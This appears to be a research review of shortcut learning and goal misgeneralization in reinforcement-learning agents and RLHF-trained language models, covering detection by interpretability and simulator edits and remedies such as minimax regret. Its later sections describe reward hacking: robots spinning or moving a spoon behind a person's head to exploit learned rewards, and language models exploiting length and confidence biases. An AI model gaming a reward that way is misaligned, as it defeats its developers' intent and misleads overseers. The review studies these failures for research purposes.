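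The researchers also checked their interpretation by changing the network's weights to make it ignore the feature for buzzsaws, then testing it on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. This is better evidence than a saliency map because it confirms a specific prediction about behaviour.

When Hilton and colleagues instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. A tester who finds a network's representation of a feature, whether core or spurious, can't assume that it is the only thing guiding the agent.

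The labels given to these features also need testing. According to Hilton and colleagues, the network used coins to calculate its value estimates, but Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to their critic. The two groups studied different networks and slightly different versions of the game, so both findings may be correct. The "coin" feature may have responded partly to the wall that stood next to every coin in training. The background shape that the network mistook for a coin was also next to a wall. Measuring the feature's response to coins in the middle of a level would test this explanation.

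Interpreting a network's features may work worst on the policies most likely to have shortcuts. When Hilton and colleagues trained networks on only 100 levels, the features were much harder to interpret, and some responded to irrelevant background objects. The value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggested that the network had memorized how many steps remained. These networks completed 62% to 64% of new levels, compared with 99% for networks trained on 100,000 levels.

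Two researchers rated the features of each network without being told how many levels it had trained on, though they could partly guess the number from how smoothly the value estimates rose. They considered 4% to 53% of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and 70% to 96% in those trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if training is diverse enough, but they regard this hypothesis as highly unproven.

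Researchers have also tried to steer a policy by changing its internal activations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a cheese-seeking agent whose goal was in the top right of the maze during training. The researchers found channels (parts of a network layer) that tracked the cheese's location, and replaced their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. When the cheese in that other maze was in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

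The network appears to contain information about the cheese as well as a tendency to go to the old location. This is compatible with the finding that classifiers with a shortcut often learn the core feature too. But the edited network receives conflicting information, since its other channels still respond to the original maze. The agent may go to the top right partly because of this conflict, so the experiment has a version of the impossible-state problem.

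The decision trees for Pong avoid some of these difficulties because the policy itself consists of readable rules. They revealed a shortcut that the researchers hadn't been looking for. But the trees use only objects and relations that people chose in advance, so they can't reveal a shortcut based on anything else, such as a pattern in the background. Delfosse and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of objects doesn't capture the layout of a maze. A tree trained separately from an ordinary network can only suggest what the network might be doing, so the researchers had to test the networks with altered versions of Pong.

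### What simulators make easier

Detection can be easier for policies than for classifiers because researchers usually train policies in simulators, where they can move an object, remove an enemy or restart from the same state as often as they like. After each change, the simulator renders a consistent image and computes what happens next. Images in the Waterbirds dataset, by contrast, are composites, so a classifier may react to traces of the editing.

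Simulators also remove the sampling problem once the tester knows what to look for. If the two features diverge in 0.1% of ordinary episodes, the tester can create a version where they always diverge and collect 30 exceptions in 30 episodes instead of about 30,000. Blüml and colleagues tested each agent in each variation with 30 episodes, which was enough to distinguish a score of 18 in Pong from one of −15.

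Testers can also alter a simulator to find out what goal an agent has learned. In CoinRun, when the end wall was made passable, the agent ran straight through it, which ruled out the idea that its goal was to reach the wall. A set of labelled photographs does not allow an equivalent experiment.

These advantages depend on having a good simulator. A robot that trains in the real world can't repeat a moment exactly, and moving the furniture between trials is slow. Atrey and colleagues note that testers who can't alter the environment can imitate some changes by editing pixels, but that brings back the problem of unnatural images. Blüml and colleagues caution that results from stylized Atari games may not apply to more realistic settings.

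Even with a simulator, the tester has to work out which feature to change. Researchers had been training neural networks to play Atari games since at least 2013, and the opponent in Pong had always followed the ball. They could have made it stand still at any time by changing one value in the game's memory, but they ran that test only in 2024, after a decision tree gave them a reason to try it.

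## Removing a shortcut from a policy

Most remedies for shortcuts in classifiers change the training data, either by giving more weight to examples that break the spurious correlation or by adding new ones. Policies train on levels and episodes instead of labelled photographs, so their designers also need a way to find or build levels that break the correlation.

### Minimax regret

Group DRO trains a classifier mainly on the group where its loss is highest. The nearest counterpart for policies is minimax regret, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

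Suppose the coin is at the end of 98% of training levels and somewhere else in the other 2%. One policy always runs to the end, so it earns a reward of 1 in the ordinary levels and 0 in the exceptions. A second always fetches the coin and earns 1 in every level. A third also goes for the coin, but slightly less skillfully, and averages 0.97 in every level.

| Policy | Expected return | Highest regret in any level |
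|---|---|---|
| Runs to the end | 0.98 | 1 |
| Fetches the coin | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fetches the coin clumsily | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Ordinary training ranks policies by expected return. The policy that runs to the end has an expected return 0.02 below the best, so training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may end with this policy. It also ranks above the clumsy policy, which has the right goal. If training instead ranks policies by their highest regret, the policy that runs to the end is by far the worst of the three.

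Let G(π; Λ) be the expected regret of policy π when the levels come from the distribution Λ. Minimax regret training solves

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ).

The inner maximum represents an adversary that may choose any mixture of levels. It would choose only levels with the coin elsewhere against the policy that runs to the end. Group DRO has the same form, but its maximum is over labelled groups rather than over all the levels in the environment.

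Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings a policy's highest regret within ε of the minimum, its expected return is within ε of the best possible on every distribution of levels, including the one in use. That minimum is zero, because a policy that sees the whole level can in principle act optimally in each one. The trained policy's average regret is therefore at most ε on any distribution. With ε = 0.02, it loses at most 0.02 in use, whereas ordinary training with the same ε allowed a loss of more than 0.45 in the earlier example.

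The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't observe everything that matters. Suppose two mazes look the same to the agent, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other. No policy is optimal in both, so some regret is unavoidable. If the adversary concentrates on such mazes, training doesn't push the agent to reduce its regret in other mazes below that amount.

### Why regret and not the lowest return

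Training on the levels with the lowest return doesn't require knowing the best attainable return, but it can fail if some levels are impossible. If walls enclose the cheese in a maze, every policy earns 0 there. The lowest return over all levels is then 0 both for a policy with a shortcut and for one without, so the objective has the same value for both. Regret in that maze is also 0 for both policies, so an adversary that selects levels with high regret doesn't select that maze.

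Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an adversary that looked for levels with low returns, using mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner. For most training distributions, about 80% of the levels it stored were impossible to solve, compared with around 18% of ordinary levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from.

Group DRO can run into a similar problem if many images in a group have the wrong label. No classifier that generalizes can achieve a low loss on such a group, so group DRO may keep giving it extra weight. Subtracting the best attainable loss would help, but nobody knows that loss for a collection of photographs. In a simple maze, a program can calculate the best attainable return from the shortest path to the cheese.

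### Results in three gridworlds

The experiments used three types of maze, each 13 by 13 squares, in which the agent is a mouse. In the first, the cheese is normally in the top left corner, but in exceptions it is elsewhere. In the second, the cheese is normally on a dish, but in exceptions it is away from the dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests that normally has 3 keys and 10 chests, but in exceptions has 10 keys and 3 chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of exceptions in training from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents only on exceptions.

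All the agents learned with PPO, but their training levels came from different sources. Domain randomization, the baseline, draws levels from a fixed distribution. Prioritized level replay samples new levels, estimates the current policy's regret in them and stores those with the highest regret. The policy trains only on the stored levels. ACCEL also edits stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into an exception, but they could produce more versions of an exception already stored.

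Domain randomization needed about 10% of training levels to be exceptions in the corner mazes and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish mazes. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough to correct much of the behaviour, so the necessary share depends on the task. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% in the corner mazes. ACCEL did well in all three environments with only one exception per 100,000 training levels when it had access to the exact best return for each level.

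The regret-based methods had the advantage of more computation. They trained on the same number of steps as the baseline but played extra episodes to estimate regret, which nearly doubled the training time. Training the baseline for longer didn't fully close the gap. The researchers extended domain randomization in the dish mazes from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of the mazes were exceptions, the agent gradually stopped heading for the dish. With fewer exceptions, it still did worse than most of the regret-based agents had done after 200 million steps.

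The dish mazes also show that an easier shortcut needs a stronger remedy. The agent's observations normally contained the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the dish's position also appeared just once, even domain randomization was usually fairly successful. Repeating it made domain randomization much more likely to fail, but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

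Current methods often fail to find the minimax policy that the theorem describes. As exceptions became rarer, the adversaries found fewer of them, and most methods eventually failed. In a test with one maze and 122 possible positions for the cheese, some policies also reached the cheese in most positions but failed in others.

A more basic difficulty is estimating regret when nobody can calculate the best possible return. In practice, these methods use the highest return the agent has achieved in the level instead. Suppose a level has three chests within reach, but the agent has never opened more than one and still opens one. Ignoring discounting, the estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. The level then appears solved, so the algorithm is unlikely to keep it. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests, where the agent seldom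 achieves a high return in the exceptions by chance.

### Levels that the generator can't produce

If the training distribution contains no exceptions, level replay has none to select. ACCEL had the same problem when its edits did not move the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed the edits to move the cheese to any square, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even without exceptions in the original distribution. This still required a person to write an editing rule that could produce the missing exceptions.

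In another variant of that rule, every edit chose a new position for the cheese, but put it in the corner as often as the original distribution did. This variant did worse than the one that never moved the cheese, because editing an exception usually turned it back into an ordinary level.

Counterexamples can help even when they cover only some cases. In a further experiment, the cheese in the counterexample levels appeared only in a limited region around the corner. The regret-based methods gave these levels more weight, and in some cases the agents learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the region.

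This kind of repair is much easier in a simulator than with bird photographs, because the reward function immediately supplies the correct feedback for every new maze. Minimax regret therefore doesn't need group labels or a list of suspected shortcuts, but it does need a reward function that is correct in unusual levels, an assumption that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. If the reward were wrong in a few rare levels, a policy with the right goal would have high regret there, and the adversary would give those levels more weight.

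### Changing one feature of a recorded state

Designers can also create counterexamples by altering data the agent has already collected. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applies this to correlations that result from a hidden common cause. In its driving example, traffic is heavy by day and light at night because of human activity that the car doesn't observe. Brightness has no effect on traffic, but a policy may learn to treat the two as linked and then fail in heavy traffic at night.

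Robust reinforcement learning usually prepares a policy for small random disturbances, which don't turn day into night. Ding and colleagues instead seek the policy with the best return in the worst case over the hidden cause c:

max_π min_{P ∈ U} E[return | c ~ P],

where U contains all distributions of c within a chosen distance of the one in training. They prove that in some environments with T steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, this policy's worst-case return is at least T/8 higher than that of the usual robust policy, however large the disturbances that policy prepares for. They constructed those environments for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show that such a large difference is typical.

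The practical algorithm, RSC-SAC, doesn't need to know the hidden cause. It takes a recorded state s, picks one feature i at random and replaces its value with the value from another recorded state k. It chooses the k that maximizes

(sᵢ − sₖᵢ)² / Σ (sⱼ − sₖⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The chosen state therefore differs a lot in feature i and little in everything else.

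Suppose the algorithm is changing the brightness of a state with a brightness of 1.0 and a traffic density of 0.9. A night scene with values of 0 and 0.1 scores 1/0.64 ≈ 1.6. A dusk scene with values of 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.64/0.01 = 64, so the algorithm copies its brightness. The result is a dark scene with a traffic density of 0.9, a combination that may never have occurred in training.

The algorithm also needs the reward and next state for the altered scene, which a learned model predicts. Its training penalizes the use of many inputs, to keep it from reproducing the false correlation. The policy then trains on a mixture of real and altered data, using soft actor-critic (SAC).

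Ding and colleagues built eight tasks in simulators for driving and robot arms. In four, the spurious correlation involves an irrelevant feature, such as brightness. In the other four, both correlated features, such as the positions of a door and its handle, matter to the task. The table shows rewards after the correlation changed, as a fraction of ordinary SAC's reward in the training environment.

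| Task | Correlated features | SAC | SAC trained with random noise | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | One irrelevant | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Car type | One irrelevant | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Lift | One irrelevant | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | One irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Behavior | Both relevant | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Both relevant | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Stack | Both relevant | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
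| Door | Both relevant | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC did best in every task and still scored between 0.92 and 1.06 in the original environments. Policies trained with random noise often did worse than ordinary SAC after the change. These results are stronger evidence about shortcuts than most tests of generalization, because the researchers introduced a specific correlation and then broke it.

They also tried a simpler remedy, a penalty that encourages SAC's networks to use fewer inputs. It helped when one of the features was irrelevant, but not when both mattered. As in navigation, a policy that needs both features does worse without one of them.

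The share of altered data also mattered. With 1%, RSC-SAC behaved much like ordinary SAC. It worked well with 20% to 70%, but with more than 80% it did worse both before and after the change. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that altering single features can break genuine relationships as well as spurious ones. They tested the method only on short lists of state variables, where each number has a clear meaning, whereas copying one pixel from another image wouldn't produce a useful counterexample.

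### Invariance and decorrelation

Invariant risk minimization looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment. A related approach for policies uses bisimulation, which treats two states as similar if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states. In an environment without randomness, a simple version of the distance between two states s and u is

d(s, u) = |r_s − r_u| + γ · d(s′, u′),

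where r_s and r_u are the rewards that follow under the current policy, and s′ and u′ are the next states. If two images differ only in the background, and the policy acts the same way in both, the distance is zero. A network trained to reproduce these distances therefore has an incentive to ignore the background. But if two features always occur together, as the coin and the end of the level do in CoinRun, the distances are the same whichever of them the network uses.

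Ding and colleagues included a bisimulation method, DBC, in their comparison. In the four driving tasks, it scored 0.75 to 0.86 in the training environment and 0.16 to 0.68 after the correlation changed. In the four robot tasks, it scored at most 0.31 even in the training environment, so its low scores after the change are weak evidence about whether invariance works.

DBC did better on images in *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation*, by Huang, Sun and colleagues. They trained simulated bodies to move in front of varied video backgrounds, then tested them on new backgrounds. The table compares domain randomization, DBC, an improved bisimulation method called AMBS, and SGFD, the method they propose.

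| Task | Domain randomization | DBC | AMBS | SGFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 712 | 801 | 927 | 959 |
| Walker, running | 231 | 332 | 399 | 421 |
| Cheetah, running | 340 | 312 | 518 | 600 |
| Finger, spinning | 861 | 664 | 925 | 966 |
| Finger, turning | 947 | 931 | 967 | 984 |

AMBS beat domain randomization in all five tasks, but DBC did so in only two. Invariant risk minimization has a similarly mixed record on image datasets.

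SGFD reweights recorded samples, much as some methods for classifiers reweight images. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a robot grasps objects, and the heavier ones are usually lower down. The robot may then adjust its force to an object's height instead of its weight. Suppose 45 of 100 samples show heavy objects in low positions, 45 show light objects in high positions, and the other two combinations have 5 samples each. If each of the 10 exceptions counts as 5 samples and each of the others as 0.56, all four combinations count equally and the correlation disappears.

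In images, a network has to extract the features first, and there are too many pairs of features to decorrelate them all with a limited number of samples. SGFD therefore concentrates on features that differ between the training environments. It trains a classifier to recognize which environment an image came from, and uses a saliency map to see which features reveal this. It then chooses the sample weights w to minimize

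Σ pᵢ pⱼ · Cᵢⱼ(w),

where pᵢ is high if feature i helps to identify the environment, and Cᵢⱼ(w) measures how strongly features i and j depend on each other in the weighted data.

Unlike an invariant representation, this method keeps the features it finds, which helps if the environments differ in something the policy needs, such as the length of a robot's arm. Its lead over AMBS in the table is fairly small, though. The test also introduced new backgrounds rather than reversing a known correlation between background and reward, so it doesn't show how well the method removes an established shortcut.

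### Shuffling the network's features

Data augmentation alters training images in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer. Since a policy often needs to know exactly where things are, cropping or covering parts of the image can remove essential information. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) introduces CLOP, a method that alters the network's internal features instead. The last convolutional layer produces a grid in which each cell describes part of the image. During training, CLOP randomly swaps neighbouring cells, so an enemy may appear slightly to one side but doesn't vanish.

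CLOP was tested with PPO agents trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and evaluated on the full range of levels. It reduced the gap between training and test scores in 15 games, and by roughly 30% on average across all 16. In the game BigFish, the test score rose from 4.3 to 19.2. In three other games, both scores fell. Covering random blocks of the input image, a common form of augmentation for classifiers, often made PPO worse.

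These gains probably come from less reliance on details of individual levels, such as the exact arrangement of the background. CLOP is unlikely to correct a policy's tendency to run to the end of the level in CoinRun, because swapping neighbouring cells moves the coin and the wall only a little and leaves them close together. To break that correlation, the augmentation would have to move the coin to another part of the level. Bertoin and Rachelson tested CLOP on the ordinary version of the game, where the coin is always at the end, and the score rose only from 9.0 to 9.1.

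### Feedback from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) use a language model to suggest counterexamples and to judge behaviour in them. They trained a PPO agent in the Procgen game Maze, with the cheese in a region around the upper right corner. After 50 million steps, they showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 of the agent's episodes as text and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the answer included the possibility that the agent had learned the cheese's location.

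Nait El Barj and Sautory then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places. GPT-4 picked the better episode in each of 1,800 pairs, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict these preferences. The agent then trained for another 25 million steps in the original mazes, but with rewards from the reward model. It never trained in the mazes with the cheese elsewhere, because the researchers wanted a method for cases where designers can't change the training environment or don't have a reward function for new situations.

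The agent found the cheese in the test more often than an ordinary PPO agent for 7 of the 10 region sizes, with the largest improvement at size 4. It did no better when the cheese was always in the corner itself. In that case, going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same in all the original mazes. A reward model may have learned to penalize the wrong behaviour, but the penalty has no effect if the agent never encounters a situation where it applies.

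GPT-4 was better at judging behaviour than at performing the task. It correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese for 77 of 100 paths, half of which reached it, but solved only 10% of the mazes it was given. A more capable language model would presumably make fewer mistakes as a judge, but wouldn't solve the problem at the smallest region size. The experiment also doesn't compare the method with the simpler remedy of training the agent directly in the suggested mazes, which anyone with a simulator and a reliable reward could do.

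### When the critic keeps the proxy

A repair may have to correct the critic as well as the actor. Bertoin and Rachelson applied CLOP only to the actor, arguing that overfitting in the critic does no harm because PPO uses the critic only on states it trains on. That is plausible while the training levels stay the same. But if designers try to remove a shortcut by adding levels where it fails, the critic's value estimates will initially be wrong for some of the new states.

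Suppose a CoinRun agent has run past a coin and is heading for the end wall, and the critic still expects the coin to be there. One step to the right raises its value estimate from 0.60 to 0.62. With no reward and γ = 0.999, the simple one-step estimate of the advantage is

0 + 0.999 × 0.62 − 0.60 ≈ +0.02.

The update then makes running right more likely, although there is no coin ahead. If the estimate instead uses the rewards from the rest of the episode, which are all zero, the advantage is 0 − 0.60 = −0.60, and the update makes the step less likely. PPO normally mixes the two kinds of estimate, so how quickly the policy stops running right depends partly on how soon the critic lowers its value estimate for the end of the level.

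SGFD has a related weakness. Huang and colleagues apply the sample weights to the actor's objective, which relies on the critic's action values. If those values depend on a spurious feature, decorrelating the actor's data may not be enough to remove the shortcut.

Correcting a policy also leads it to new states. A CoinRun agent that learns to turn back for the coin approaches obstacles from the other side, where it has little experience, and it may learn new shortcuts there. Designers therefore can't assume that a balanced set of episodes will stay balanced. Prioritized level replay and ACCEL partly address this by updating their regret estimates as the policy changes.

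### Whether retraining the last layer would work

Retraining only the last layer helps a classifier when the earlier layers already represent the core feature. Some policies may also represent the core feature in their earlier layers, such as the maze-solving network with channels that tracked the cheese.

However, a policy's last layer has to compute something more complex than a classifier's does. Once a network has a feature for "waterbird", a weighted sum is enough to produce the label. In a maze, the cheese's location doesn't determine the next move, because the agent also has to find a way around the walls. If the earlier layers have learned to compute routes only to the corner, a new last layer can't turn the cheese's location into a route. A new last layer is more promising in CoinRun, where the agent can often reach the coin by moving towards it and jumping over obstacles.

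To test whether retraining only the last layers removes the shortcut, researchers could start with CoinRun agents trained with the coin moved away from the end of the level in 0%, 2% or 10% of levels. They would freeze the earlier layers and use PPO to train new last layers for the actor and the critic in levels with the coin in random places. They could then compare how often each agent misses the coin when it is visible and when it is invisible.

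Interpreting the result would require three comparisons. Retraining the whole network on the same levels would show how much improvement is possible. Retraining the last layer on the original levels would show whether any gain comes from the new data or from retraining itself, a distinction that mattered for classifiers. Training a new last layer on features from a randomly initialized network would show how much the last layer can learn without the earlier training.

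If the new last layer gave most of the improvement of full retraining, the agent must already have had a usable representation of the coin. If it gave little, the researchers could train a simple classifier on the frozen features to predict whether the coin is to the agent's left or right. A classifier that failed would suggest that the agent had never learned to locate the coin. If the classifier succeeded, that would mean the features contain the coin's direction, and the agent has trouble either using it to choose actions or handling the new states it reaches once it starts to follow the coin.

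## Shortcuts in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose actions are tokens (words or parts of words). The remedies for game-playing agents rely on a reward function that is correct even in unusual levels, but designers of language models often lack one because no program can reliably calculate how helpful an essay is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as rewards. Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics, developers can reward correct answers directly, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

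A language model can acquire a shortcut in two ways. First, the reward model may rely on a shortcut, and the language model then learns to produce whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly. This is reward hacking, but it originates in an ordinary shortcut in a learned predictor. Second, the reward may be correct, and the language model may still come to rely on an irrelevant cue in its prompts, much as the CoinRun agent relied on the end of the level.

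### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. The usual method assumes that the probability of preferring answer B to answer A is

P(B preferred) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the reward model's score. With scores of 2 for B and 1 for A, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This is classification with two labels and a cross-entropy loss, so the findings on classifiers should apply to it directly. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term reward confusion for causal confusion that occurs at this stage.

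The clearest demonstration comes from simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 pairs of robot trajectories, using preferences they calculated from a known true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
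|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so reinforcement learning had successfully optimised that reward. In the first task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Faster joint movement was weakly correlated with higher reward in the training data, and the policy spun much faster than any robot in that data. In the training data for the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so moving it further back was an improvement. The policy moved it towards the person's head and even behind it.

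Such faults would barely lower accuracy on a classifier's test set, because the weak correlation with speed affected few comparisons. Reinforcement learning, however, pushes the policy toward situations where the learned reward is highest, and the reward model may have no data on those situations. The reward model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the policy that will result. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%.

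Tien and colleagues also distinguished the reward model's failure from the policy's. When they removed information about the food from the reward model's input in the feeding task, the resulting policy succeeded only 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the input included everything relevant. A policy that also lacked information about the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information had harmed only reward learning. Penalizing the policy for leaving the reward model's training data, an obvious remedy, made performance even worse.

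### Length and format

Reward models for language often favour long answers, whether or not the answers are helpful. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages among the features that can distort scores. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the rank correlation between score and length was 0.27, 0.30 and 0.37 in three reward models. Such a correlation doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, since longer answers may contain more useful information. The correlation is also difficult to remove. One correction raised the correlation of 0.37 to 0.44 on data unlike the data it was fitted to.

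Collecting more preferences of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier theoretical result that reliance on spurious features persists even with unlimited data. This can happen because the preferred answers are longer on average, or because differences in length correlate with differences in quality. Both are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from, as is the correlation between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds.

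The proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a spurious feature, with the winner chosen at random. Moya and colleagues work this out for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In their simplified model, a tie changes the weights on spurious features in proportion to

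tanh(m/2) · d,

where d is the difference in spurious features and m is the difference between the rewards that the language model implicitly assigns to the two answers. If m is zero, the tie has no effect. For the same d, a tie with a margin of 2 pushes about 7.6 times as hard as one with a margin of 0.2. Choosing ties with large margins therefore reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also trains reward models on neutral pairs with a tie label. Like the group labels in Waterbirds, these methods require somebody to decide which changes leave the quality of an answer the same.

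*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights of existing pairs instead. It uses simple rules to produce versions of each preferred answer with the same content but different formatting, tone or wording. If such a change greatly alters the answer's lead over the rejected one, the pair may teach a shortcut, so it counts for less in training. Apart from an extra penalty for changes that reverse the preference, the weight is 1 minus the average change in the lead, with a minimum of 0.1. For example, if the lead falls from 2.0 to 1.4, the weight is 0.4. *Just Train Twice*, by contrast, gives more weight to examples that contradict the shortcut.

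On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, DynaCF raised accuracy in the hard comparisons from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Accuracy in the easy comparisons hardly changed. Choosing between two answers at random would give 50%, so the smaller model only improved from worse than chance to chance. Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's accuracy in the hard comparisons to 38.5%, presumably because the model had not yet formed the shortcuts the weights were meant to counteract.

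Other repairs target the reward model's representation. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, which splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and discards the length part when training the language model. Combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models often make the same errors. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal features and reports lower sensitivity to length and to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users rather than inform them.

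### Whether a repaired reward model trains a better policy

A small bias in a reward model can have a large effect on the policy. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model, π_ref. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best policy under this penalty:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but padding earns one of them an extra 0.1. With β = 0.02, the padded answer becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the formula shows why a bias that rarely changes the ranking of answers can still dominate behaviour.

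Lamparth and colleagues tested the effects of removing one bias, toward longer answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with GRPO and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward model's score, using three penalty strengths and four random seeds for each. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest value, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose on average from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less predictive of whether its answers were correct. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

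The researchers interpret this as the policy exploiting confidence once it could no longer exploit length. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Their explanation is less certain, since a model that has to write less may leave out its hedges and the steps that help it recall a fact.

They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers, even one that uses the true reward, can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers the true reward. In the proof, the same repaired reward model leads to different outcomes with four different starting policies, but its score is the same each time. The result applies to tests such as RM-Bench. The DynaCF experiments didn't train a policy on the repaired reward model.

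Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction for reward models' preference for longer answers. When they pooled answers to different prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt. Among such answers, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was larger in magnitude than before. The researchers also surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it worked. They recommend training policies on the repaired reward, or at least using it to select answers, and then measuring correctness along with length, confidence and sycophancy.

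### Irrelevant cues and needless searches

*Spurious Tool Use* examines the other route, in which the language model forms a shortcut even though its answers are scored correctly. The agent was Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with access to web search and a Python interpreter. It was trained on 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, for which search is useful, and 500 math problems from DeepMath, for which Python is useful. Another language model judged each final answer, and the agent received a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

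In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to every question of one kind. Three cues suggested searching: a tag that looked like metadata from a web index, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others suggested programming: the header of a notebook cell, the first line of a Python script, and a tag with the word "code". They then trained the agent with GRPO for 30 steps, or about two passes over the data, with 64 questions per step and eight answers to each question.

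In a counterfactual test, the researchers gave the agent each mathematical problem with and without the cue and compared how often it searched the web. They used new DeepMath problems and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table shows the results for cues that had accompanied every factual question in training.

| Cue | Increase in searches, DeepMath | Accuracy with and without cue, DeepMath | Increase in searches, GSM8K | Accuracy with and without cue, GSM8K |
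|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 19.9 points | 53.4% / 54.0% | 39.2 points | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Reference tag | 7.7 points | 56.4% / 57.8% | 20.1 points | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 21.7 points | 48.8% / 57.4% | 9.5 points | 81.6% / 93.4% |

Before training, the same cues changed the search rate by at most 0.4 points. In agents trained without any cue, they changed it by at most 1.8 points. The large increases therefore came from the correlation in training.

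The study then weakened the correlation for the answer-tag instruction by giving the cue to some mathematical problems too.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Increase in searches, DeepMath | Increase in searches, GSM8K | Accuracy with and without cue, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points | 81.6% / 93.4% |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points | 86.2% / 91.2% |
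| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points | 87.2% / 89.6% |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | 91.2% / 94.2% |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points | 91.4% / 94.6% |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points | 91.4% / 91.0% |

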